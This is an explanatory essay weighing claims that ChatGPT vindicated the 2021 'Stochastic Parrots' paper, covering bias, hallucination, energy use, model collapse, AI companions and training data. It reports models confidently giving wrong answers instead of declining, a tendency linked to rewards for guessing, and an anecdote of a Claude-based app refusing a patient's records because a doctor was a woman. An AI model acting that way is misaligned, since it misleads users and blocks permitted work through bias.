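# The claim that ChatGPT vindicated the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper

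## What the 2021 paper said, and who later called it right

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is a critique of large language models, which are computer systems that learn to predict pieces of text from the text around them. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, as was her co-author Angelina McMillan-Major. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had co-led Google's AI ethics research team. The four presented the paper in March 2021 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

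Twenty months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and journalists, other researchers and the authors themselves began to say that events had vindicated the paper. Critics reply that the warnings were neither new nor precise, and that the authors were wrong about what language models do. These two complaints need separate answers, because the paper's warnings about biased text and energy use could be correct even if it was wrong about whether language models understand anything.

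### Language models in late 2020

When Bender and colleagues wrote the paper, developers were competing to build larger language models. Size is usually measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. BERT, a Google model that many researchers had built on since 2018, had 340 million. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text. By the time the paper came out, Google researchers had described Switch-C, which had 1.57 trillion parameters, more than 4,000 times as many as BERT. Bender and colleagues expected models to keep growing for as long as larger ones performed better.

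In 2021 there was no mass-market chatbot. OpenAI let selected developers use GPT-3 through an online interface, but most language models ran inside other products, where users didn't see them. In an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender gives the example of automatic transcription. One component proposes several word sequences that could fit the sound, and the language model ranks them by how much they resemble its training text. The content still comes from the person who spoke. Bender told the podcast Technology and Security that generating new text was a fringe use, and she recalls that the authors thought they were "on thin ice" in the part of the paper about it.

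This supports the vindication claim only partly. The pages that later looked most far-sighted concerned something few people did at the time, but GPT-3 had already been producing passable paragraphs for months, and "Stochastic Parrots" cites a case from October 2020 in which someone released a GPT-3 bot on Reddit.

### The argument of the paper

"Stochastic Parrots" begins with the carbon emissions and financial cost of training language models. Its figures come from earlier work by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who had estimated the emissions from training and the price of small gains in accuracy. In machine translation, an improvement of 0.1 points on the standard score could cost $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues then ask who is harmed and who benefits. They mention the residents of the Maldives, whose islands may be under water by 2100, and the 800,000 people recently hit by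 floods in Sudan. Nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

"Stochastic Parrots" also argues that even a very large collection of web text does not represent everyone. OpenAI had assembled GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users linked to, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can make the skew worse. The makers of one big dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which would also remove some writing by and for LGBTQ people. The paper uses the term "documentation debt" for the situation in which developers hold undocumented data that is now too large to document. It recommends collecting only as much data as the documentation budget can cover.

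The third complaint is about wasted research. BERT and its successors were scoring highly on one test of language understanding after another, and about 26% of a sample of papers from three leading conferences cited BERT. Bender and colleagues argued that the models did so without understanding language. If so, researchers were spending years on scores from which they learned little, and neglecting methods that need less data and could serve more languages.

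"Stochastic Parrots" then turns to the risks of generated text. Its title refers to a system that joins word sequences by probability without reference to meaning. People who read fluent text assume that somebody meant it, and the paper derives a long list of possible harms from this. Models repeat the prejudices in their training data, and their output may end up in the training data of later models. Students can get term papers written for them, and extremists can fill message boards with imaginary sympathisers. A smooth translation can hide a mistake, as in 2017, when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The paper also warns that people can extract personal information from a model that has memorised it. Most of the list reflects a worry that synthetic text enters conversations without anyone being accountable for it.

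"Stochastic Parrots" recommends that researchers weigh costs before starting, document their data, imagine in advance how a project might fail, and consult the people it could hurt. The authors raise the possibility of watermarking synthetic text to make it detectable. They also argue that the field should back off "from the path of ever larger LMs", and they call work on imitating human behaviour a bright line in ethics.

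Most of this is a list of risks without dates or probabilities, but a few sentences go further. The authors "foresee" that models will reproduce and amplify the biases in their input. They think it unlikely that even large corporations could retrain models often enough to keep up with changing social language. In a footnote, they judge that automatic captions may never be good enough to replace human ones. These claims are easier to check than the rest, because a statement that something *could* happen comes true the first time it happens anywhere.

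### The dispute at Google

The paper was famous before the public could read it. Google had asked Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names, as Kahn reported in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this* (2020). On 2 December 2020 Gebru announced that the company had forced her out, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Google's account is that she had set conditions for staying, which it would not meet, and that it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper left out relevant recent research on making large models more efficient and on reducing their bias. The published version describes techniques for shrinking models and tools for measuring energy use, but it has little on reducing bias in a model after training. Mitchell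 signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", and Google fired her in February 2021. The affair gave the paper an audience that few conference papers get, but it is weak evidence that the warnings were bold. A writer at Language Log, in *Stochastic parrots*, found the turmoil unnecessary and thought the paper "should not really have ruffled any feathers".

### The vindication claim, 2022 to 2026

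The first claim of vindication came five months before ChatGPT. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that LaMDA, a chatbot the company was testing, was sentient. Gebru and Mitchell responded in the *Washington Post* that they had warned Google that people might come to believe such a thing. Bender had made a related argument in the *Guardian*, on 14 June according to *Media*, her running list of press appearances. This is one of the better matches between the paper and a later event, because "Stochastic Parrots" had described readers finding a mind behind fluent text, and Lemoine did so despite being a trained engineer.

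ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, and by the following March retrospectives on the paper had begun to appear. Tech Brew's *How Google's 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future* was prompted by Google's shares losing $100 billion in value after its new chatbot, Bard, made a mistake in a promotional video. Alex Hanna told the newsletter that the paper had been "pretty prescient". Hanna had reason to favor the paper, having worked on the same Google team as Gebru before becoming director of research at the institute Gebru founded. On 17 March that institute held Stochastic Parrots Day, an online event to mark the paper's second anniversary.

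Later that month, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Its drafters cited the 2021 paper in support. In a statement on 31 March, the paper's four authors agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, but rejected its emphasis on hypothetical powerful minds over harms already under way. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, people with quite different fears were treating the paper as a forerunner.

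In the general press, a writer for Rolling Stone India, looking back after about two years, noted that language models were writing term papers for students and recipes for home cooks, and recalled a chatbot that had told a reporter to leave his wife. Of these examples, the 2021 paper specifically mentions only term papers, though its general worry about fluent text covers the others. In January 2024 the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023, which shows that the phrase had spread but not whether it was accurate.

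The most sweeping version of the claim is an article titled *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true*, which a user named thdr posted on the programmers' forum Hacker News in June 2026. A reader in the discussion names Darren O'Connor as its author. A Latent Space (2026) news listing dates the post to 4 June and summarizes the article's thesis as the claim that every warning came true despite the industry's efforts to downplay them. The article lists five warnings, some of which match the 2021 paper more closely than others.

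| Warning, as the 2026 article puts it | What Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Larger models would seem fluent but have no understanding of language | The same, as a statement about models that already existed |
| Models would absorb and amplify bias | The same, and one of the few explicit forecasts |
| Environmental cost | The same, with most of the figures for training |
| Datasets too large for anyone to audit | Very close: data too large to document afterwards |
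| Power over language and culture would pass to the few companies able to pay for training | Only the ingredients: high costs as a barrier to entry, and web text that favours dominant views |

The fifth fits least well, and the article adds that it was the one Google cared about most. Dean's stated objections concerned energy and bias. In the same discussion, one reader pointed out that "Stochastic Parrots" had raised the recycling of synthetic text into training data as a possibility, whereas the article treats it as a fact. Another asked whether people who celebrate the paper still want models cut back to the size of GPT-2. That is a fair challenge to the word "all", since the list leaves out the advice to stop building larger models, which the industry ignored.

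Bender gave her own account of the phrase on 30 June 2026, in an interview with Gwendolyn Rak for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. According to AInauten News' summary of *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"* (2026), she said that the phrase applied specifically to large language models that generate synthetic text and was never a label for all of AI. She had published an essay on the phrase in May, and Mitchell also wrote one that year. By October, the artist and writer Salvaggio (2026) was calling the phrase "an increasingly contested analogy" in *🎯🦜*.

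Gebru's interviews of the same year show how the content of the claim can shift. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), from August, she says that the internet "represents hegemonic views", repeating the 2021 argument almost word for word. By October she had received a Right Livelihood Award for her work on the harms and hype around AI. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses technology executives of marketing their products as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. This newer argument may well be right, but "Stochastic Parrots" gave regulation little more than one sentence, a question about whether policy could effectively govern the use of these models.

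### What the authors say they missed

Bender told Tech Brew that she had somewhat expected companies to pour resources into scale but had not necessarily foreseen the use of language models in search engines, and Gebru told the *Wall Street Journal* much the same. This is consistent with the 2021 paper, which discusses search mainly as a setting where a model might expand a user's query behind the scenes. Its one passage about people asking a model for information directly describes someone seeking "dangerous knowledge", such as tips on avoiding tax, who treats the answers as clues for a better web search, "knowing that what they were getting was synthetic and therefore not credible". Millions of people later used chatbots as reference works, many of them without that caution.

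Mitchell told the same newsletter that she had predicted fast technical progress, but not necessarily the popularity that followed. This matters for judging the paper because many of the harms it describes depend on how many people use the technology. The same flaw can have very different consequences in a tool that a few thousand developers use and a product that a billion people use.

The third gap is labour. In the *IEEE Spectrum* interview, Bender said the paper had left out the exploitation of data workers, who label examples, rate answers and screen out abusive material, often for low pay. Their work became central to products like ChatGPT, which companies shape with large numbers of human judgments after the text-prediction stage. "Stochastic Parrots" discussed at length whose words go into a dataset but said almost nothing about the people who clean it. Bender has since written about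 them, notably in a 2025 book excerpt with Hanna on the hidden labour behind AI.

### Warnings already in print

"Stochastic Parrots" cites earlier evidence for almost every harm it describes. Besides the work of Strubell's group on energy, it cites Roy Schwartz and colleagues, who had found that most of the conference papers they sampled claimed gains in accuracy and none claimed efficiency as its main contribution. Samuel Gehman and colleagues had shown that models of this kind could produce abusive text from harmless prompts. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse had tested GPT-3 as a writer of extremist propaganda. Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu had criticised careless data collection, and the paper quotes one of their sentences twice. A footnote acknowledges that OpenAI's own published description of GPT-3 had already mentioned the point about who gets onto the internet.

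OpenAI had gone further. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, included a section on broader impacts. It discussed misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent student essays and the energy used in training, and it reported tests for bias by gender, race and religion. In a separate passage on limitations, Brown and colleagues conceded that such models lack grounding in experience of the physical world. OpenAI, the company with the most to gain from GPT-3, published all this ten months before the FAccT conference. It is therefore hard to credit Bender and colleagues with discovering that large models could be biased, use a lot of energy or help people cheat.

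*ChatGPT, Language and Symbol Grounding*, a commentary on a University of Southampton blog, accepts that the 2021 paper's warnings are right but finds no new insight in them into why the models are not thinking. It argues that the distinction between form and meaning restates an older puzzle, the symbol grounding problem of how words come to be about things in the world.

The objection is reasonable but weaker than it seems, because a paper that reviews known risks ought to cite the people who found them. Bender and her colleagues did contribute something by applying the idea of documentation debt to datasets. They contributed more by connecting skewed data, fluent output, readers who assume there is a speaker, and the absence of a speaker to hold responsible. Unlike OpenAI, they also concluded that the right response was to stop. Mitchell describes her own role more modestly than her admirers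 do, and probably more accurately. She told Tech Brew that she had been doing "basic due diligence" on a technology that was about to take off, and that the moment to raise the issues "was right then". Her claim is mainly about timing, and it was correct.

### Three questions for each credited prediction

Retrospectives tend to conflate several questions, so each case requires checking whether "Stochastic Parrots" gave the warning in 2021, whether what it warned about happened, and whether the warning was new, or at least specific enough that it could have turned out wrong.

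The first check identifies warnings that later writers made more specific or added, such as the one about a few companies controlling language and culture. The second requires evidence of how common a harm is, because one bad case is enough to confirm almost any statement about risk. The claim that language models do not understand described existing systems and predicted nothing, so for that claim the second check is whether the description was correct in 2021 and whether it fits the systems people use now. The third check separates foresight from a sound summary of what specialists already knew.

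Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that people would use language models to produce term papers, and students now do so in great numbers. But the paper offered this as a "prosaic" example of misuse, and Brown and colleagues had already listed fraudulent essays as a possible misuse in 2020.

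## False statements, bias and belief in machine minds

### False statements

Bender and colleagues expected false text to do harm mainly through people who wanted to spread it. They wrote that the people behind term-paper services and extremist message boards have "no investment in the truth" of what a model writes. They also described translation software misleading honest readers, as in the arrest of the Palestinian man over his Facebook post. They thought longer and smoother translations would hide such mistakes even better from readers who can't check the original.

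"Stochastic Parrots" does not describe the now familiar case of someone asking a chatbot an ordinary question and believing a confident wrong answer, known as a hallucination. The closest it comes is an example meant to show how coherent GPT-3 could be. Bender and colleagues reprinted GPT-3's replies to questions about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force. The replies placed the group's leader, Dmitry Utkin, in the Russian parliament, where he never held a seat. Bender and colleagues comment on the text's coherence but not its accuracy.

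The best-known early example of a hallucination is Bard's mistake in Google's promotional video of February 2023. Bard's answer to a question about the James Webb Space Telescope included the false claim that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004, seventeen years before James Webb's launch. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger) links the fall in Google's shares that followed to the mistake, a disappointing company event and investors' fear that Google was losing ground to Microsoft.

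The Bard case only partly fits the 2021 argument. The answer was fluent, and the people who made the video missed the error. But Google had every reason to want the answer to be true and suffered for the mistake, whereas Bender and colleagues were worried about text that nobody would be accountable for.

How often models make things up varies a great deal. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test that their firm, Artificial Analysis, runs on leading models. It consists of expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software, each with a short exact answer, and the models have no web search or other tools. The instructions tell a model to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is:

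wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

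A rate of 59% means that when the model failed to get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of declining or giving a partly correct answer. The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is not the share of all the model's answers that are false. A model that answers most questions correctly can have a high rate and still make few false statements overall. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, these figures give the share of all questions that a model got wrong.

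| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |

A year earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5 had answered 39% of the questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 81%, so about half of its responses were false. The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis has since changed the questions. But according to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it removed the ones that had become easy for models, which should make the newer results look worse.

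Jackson and colleagues trace the guessing to incentives. Most tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance, which reinforces overconfidence during post-training, the stage that follows text prediction. If they are right, hallucination depends partly on what developers reward, and the gap between 4% and 59% suggests the same. That counts against Bender's 2023 comment to Tech Brew that the technology is "fundamentally flawed" and not on a path to something that would work well. Progress is uneven, though, as GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than the model it replaced.

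Most people use chatbots with web search and ask easier questions, so the test is a poor measure of everyday error rates. The European Broadcasting Union tested AI assistants more directly on news, and Voronoi, a site for data graphics, cites its finding that they misrepresented news content in 45% of cases. That figure counts any significant problem, including bad sourcing. The Union found major inaccuracies in about a fifth of the answers. The tests date from 2025, but that is still a lot of error for products that people treat as reference works.

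Bender and colleagues deserve credit for explaining why fluent mistakes are hard to notice. But it is a stretch to say they predicted hallucination as people now encounter it, because the relevant passages are about propaganda and translation. The general worry wasn't new either, since OpenAI had listed misinformation among the risks of GPT-3 the year before.

### Bias

The warning about bias is much more explicit. Bender and colleagues explain the mechanism step by step, starting with who writes online. Besides the skew towards men on Reddit, they note that 64% of the site's American users were between 18 and 29, and that recent surveys found only 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls. Moderation can then drive people away. The paper cites research on Twitter users who received death threats and had their own accounts suspended, while the accounts that sent the threats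 stayed up.

Crawlers then collect pages by following links, so they are more likely to miss small communities, such as older people who blog about age discrimination. OpenAI filtered the pages, keeping those that most resembled the ones Reddit users had linked to, along with Wikipedia and a collection of books. This removed a lot of gibberish, but nobody measured what else it removed. A model trained on the remaining text picks up its associations. BERT, for example, linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words.

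Amplification means that a model's output is more skewed than its training data. As a reader pointed out in the forum discussion of thdr's post, researchers had shown this before large language models existed. In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained a system to label photographs. In the training set, cooking was 33% more likely to involve women than men, and the trained system widened the gap to 68%. A system rewarded for being right as often as possible will favor the more common case when it is unsure. The 2021 forecast was therefore well supported but hardly bold. *Stochastic Parrots* itself describes bias in large models as "well established by now".

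Whether the paper's warning about bias came true depends on how one tests for it. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, tested eight models whose developers had trained them to avoid open prejudice. They adapted a psychological test in which people sort words quickly into categories. The model had to match each word in a list with one of two names or group labels, such as a man's or a woman's name with words about careers and the home. In a second test, it had to choose between two people in an everyday decision. The researchers found widespread bias across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, in models that would reject the same stereotypes if someone stated them outright.

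In *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models*, Falaah Arif Khan and colleagues (2025) gave five models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. They created 245,700 prompts by adding details such as age, race or nationality. These details didn't affect the grammar of the task, but they changed the models' confidence by as much as 40% for some groups. The models were least confident about people with two disadvantages in roles that run against the stereotype.

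A reader in the same forum discussion objected that the pronoun study used open models a generation behind, and that lending decisions matter more than a model's confidence about pronouns. The reader also doubted that the problem affects most daily use, such as questions about corporate finance. These objections have some merit, because the two studies predate the models that most people use in late 2026 and neither measures how often people are harmed.

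Single cases are even harder to interpret. Another participant had built a practice medical app on Claude in about 2025, with a receptionist and a doctor as its users. When he typed that the receptionist, Alice, was now a doctor, Claude refused to release a patient's records, on the grounds that Alice was a woman and so could not be a doctor. The refusal looks like prejudice, but the app's instructions may have implied a male doctor, and a critic asked whether the participant had tried the test with the sexes reversed.

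Post-training, then, mostly changed how openly models express bias. In 2020 researchers could get models like GPT-3 to produce abusive text with harmless prompts. The models in Bai's study had learned to reject open prejudice but kept many of the underlying associations. Bender and colleagues were right that models would reproduce bias, but they said much less about how far developers could later train away its cruder forms.

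Readers of the paper also disagreed about what counts as a fault. *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, by the computer scientist Goldberg (2021), agreed with most of the paper but argued that Bender and colleagues had taken a political position without admitting it. They wanted models to reflect the world as it should be, he argued, but a model that reflects language as people use it is just as legitimate. A model trained without slurs can't recognise one in a message it is supposed to flag. Some readers replied that Bender and colleagues had listed risks and never called for models that can't recognise slurs. One added that web text is itself a poor sample of how people use language. This second reply seems to me to weaken Goldberg's case, because a model trained on pages linked from Reddit does not reflect "the world as it is" either.

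### Value-lock

Bender and colleagues used the term "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on language models would preserve older and less inclusive ways of describing people. Their example is Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings of Black people sooner and more fully, and revised articles about earlier cases. A model trained before those revisions would have only the old versions until it was retrained, and the authors doubted that companies could afford to retrain often.

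The argument about cost has not held up well. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's knowledge cut-off as April 2026. The firm was testing it by October, and OpenAI had released a successor by mid-November. Many chatbots can also look up recent web pages while answering. A company may achieve a later cut-off by continuing to train an older model rather than retraining from scratch, but the result is similar for the user.

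The worry about content is harder to dismiss. Bender and colleagues allowed that partial retraining might work if someone chose the new texts carefully and tested whether the model's output reflected the new way of describing things. Recent data alone does not guarantee this, because it adds only a few months of writing to decades of older text. They also pointed out that a movement the press ignores will leave little text to train on, however often a company retrains its model.

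### Training on model output

Bender and colleagues worried that later models might train on generated text and pick up stereotypes and abuse that earlier models had added. Later writers often credit them with predicting "model collapse", a different problem in which models get worse in general as each generation trains on the last one's output.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first because each model under-represented unusual cases in the text it generated, leaving fewer of them in the next model's training data. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different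 colours.

This result depends on discarding the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared what happens when generated text replaces the original text in each round and when it is added to that text. They solved both cases exactly for a simple linear model. When the data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error after one. When the data accumulate, generation *i* adds error in proportion to 1/*i*², so the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first error. Their experiments with language models showed the same pattern.

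The web is closer to the second case, since old pages mostly stay available and developers can filter new ones. So models have not generally degraded from training on their own output, and Bender and colleagues never claimed they would. They warned about prejudice passing from one generation to the next. The loss of rare content is indirectly relevant to that warning, because the views and dialects of small groups are already rare in the data.

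### Belief in a mind behind the text

In conversation, people use shared knowledge to work out what the other person believes and wants. They do much the same with a book, forming a rough picture of an author they have never met. Bender and colleagues, who wrote that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder", infer that people will anthropomorphize language models in the same way, because they have no separate way of reading text that nobody meant. Older models chose each word by looking at about five words before it, and their text soon stopped making sense. GPT-3 could stay on a subject for paragraphs, so readers could keep picturing an author.

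One participant in the 2026 forum discussion thought the claim that readers supply the coherence had not held up. He argued that if they did, models should occasionally collapse into gibberish, and modern ones don't. That is a good objection to the idea that the coherence is *only* in the reader, but not to the claim that readers will imagine a person, which could be true however capable the model is.

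The claim that people attribute minds to machines that produce fluent text was not new in 2021. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. "Stochastic Parrots" cites his 1976 book on the subject and adds a reason to expect the effect to spread, which is that machine-generated text was becoming more fluent and more common. In 2022 a Google engineer said that LaMDA, the company's language model, was sentient.

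The paper's "bright line" on imitating human behaviour follows from this, since programs that do it believably "bring risk of extreme harms". A bright line normally marks something one must not do, but the authors ask only that developers understand and model the effects first. The industry went ahead on either reading, and companies now sell programs whose whole purpose is to act as a friend or partner.

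The largest recent survey, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost half of the Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% in Poland, and in most countries the usual rating was medium. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

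Other surveys had similar findings. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) covers research in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of the young people with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet reported emotional or social involvement with AI.

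These numbers show that attachment to chatbots is common. They are weaker evidence of the mistake Bender and colleagues described, which was taking a program's output for the words of a person. Someone can enjoy talking to a chatbot, and even prefer it to a relative, while knowing that it is a program. The 2021 paper also doesn't discuss people who seek company from chatbots. Its closest example is an extremist message board where a program writes posts by sympathisers who don't exist.

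It is still unclear whether AI companions do harm. In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI or AI makes them lonelier. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested causation more directly in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigning 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others (estimated effect −0.10, p = 0.03). They also met more people in person, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

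For 84.4% of these participants, the most frequent use of ChatGPT was productivity, not companionship. When they gave it up, they described asking other people for help with things they would otherwise have handed to AI. If that explanation is right, chatbots can leave people lonelier because they are more convenient to ask than other people, even when no one believes there is a mind behind the text.

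## Energy, training data and model size

Bender and colleagues warned about what it takes to build language models, as well as about false text, bias and readers imagining a mind behind the text. They wrote that at this scale "the first consideration should be the environmental cost".

### The 284-tonne estimate

The main example in "Stochastic Parrots" is a training procedure that emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year, so the procedure emitted about as much as 57 people do in a year.

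The number comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). Bender and colleagues wrote that Strubell's team had trained the model, but the team had only extrapolated from a Google experiment in which David So and colleagues had a computer try 15,000 designs for a translation model. Training the standard design once, without the search, emitted an estimated 192 pounds (87 kilograms).

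The estimate for the search works out as:

8 chips × 979 million training steps × 0.00028 hours per step × 0.2855 pounds of CO2 per chip per hour ≈ 626,000 pounds, or 284 tonnes

A month after the FAccT conference, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues showed in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that two of these inputs were wrong. So's team had searched with a smaller version of the model, which took 0.00012 hours per step. The team had also processed an eighth as many examples at a time, which needed one chip instead of eight. Correcting both inputs reduces the total to 15.2 tonnes.

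Strubell's team had also assumed standard graphics chips in an average American data centre. Google's own chips did 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of electricity, and its data centre used less power for cooling and other overheads. That leaves 3.2 tonnes, which is 1/88 of the original estimate and about what an average person emits in eight months.

Most of Patterson's co-authors worked at Google, including Jeff Dean, who had criticised the 2021 paper's treatment of energy. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and Patterson's team admitted that So's paper had scattered the necessary details across several subsections. Strubell also advised the team and suggested adding figures for five recent large models, including GPT-3, whose training emitted about 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

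Bender and colleagues made a sound point but illustrated it with a mistaken figure. The correct figure for GPT-3, the kind of model they were writing about, was almost twice as large as the one they used.

Emissions from the largest training runs have since risen greatly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, emitted 72,816 tonnes. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 150,000 tonnes, assuming all the electricity came from natural gas. Both figures are rough because xAI has published few details.

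| Training procedure | Tonnes of CO2 | Years of one person's emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Translation-model search, as cited in 2021 | 284 | 57 |
| The same search, corrected | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 552 | 110 |
| Grok 4 (2025), Stanford HAI | 72,816 | about 14,600 |
| Grok 4 (2025), Epoch AI | about 150,000 | about 30,000 |

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues at Google had been more optimistic. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), they argued that total training emissions would fall if the whole field adopted the best available practices. Efficiency makes a large difference. Stanford HAI estimates that training DeepSeek v3 emitted 597 tonnes, compared with 5,184 for the older GPT-4. But frontier companies have put most of their efficiency gains into bigger training runs.

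### Energy per query and in total

Bender and colleagues also noted that the cost of inference, or running a finished model for its users, "might greatly outweigh that of training in the long run". They deserve credit for including this, though people in the industry already knew it. Patterson's 2021 paper cites 2019 estimates by Nvidia and Amazon that inference made up 80% to 90% of machine-learning work. The share was lower at Google, where inference used around three fifths of machine-learning energy, according to a 2022 figure cited in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

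A single question to a chatbot uses very little energy. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), a study by Google's researchers of the company's own traffic, found that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, including idle machines and data-centre overheads. Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, compares this to watching television for nine seconds, and notes that, according to Google, the figure was 33 times higher a year earlier. Willison (2025) quotes a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours.

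Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, while overall electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' total consumption that year at 485 terawatt-hours and projects 950 by 2030. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres accounted for about 1.7%. That share includes non-AI work such as storing files and streaming video. Consumption in data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50% in 2025.

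Total energy use can rise even as the energy per task falls, because it also depends on how many tasks people run and how demanding those tasks are. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But the major providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier, and people increasingly use AI for video, long reasoning and multi-step work, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request.

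Reasoning models use more energy mainly because they write more. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that extended thinking produced 21% to 75% more tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, while the energy per token barely changed. Agents, which work through a task in many steps and use other software, can also use hardware inefficiently. In the same study, an agent running its steps one after another used 63 times as much energy per token as a fully loaded server. This is a worst case, since a company with many customers can use the idle capacity for other requests.

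Bender and colleagues also worried that data centres would take clean electricity away from other uses. Patterson and colleagues called this a fallacy in a 2021 paper, because companies like Google pay for new wind and solar farms. The evidence since then supports both sides. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. But the IEA also expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas generation on site by 2030, mostly in the United States, and Epoch AI reports that mobile gas turbines supplied most of the power for training Grok 4. The 2021 warning about energy was right about the direction, but AI is still a small part of the climate problem. The IEA projects that data centres will cause about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035.

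### Documentation debt

Bender and colleagues borrowed the term "documentation debt" from software, where code is harder to maintain if programmers don't explain it. Training data can grow too large to document after it has been collected. GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of text would take one person roughly 700 years to read without a break. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much data as they could afford to document, and to record why they chose each source, what uses the data suited and whom mistakes might hurt. Without such records, they argued, people harmed by a model have no way to trace the cause or hold anyone to account.

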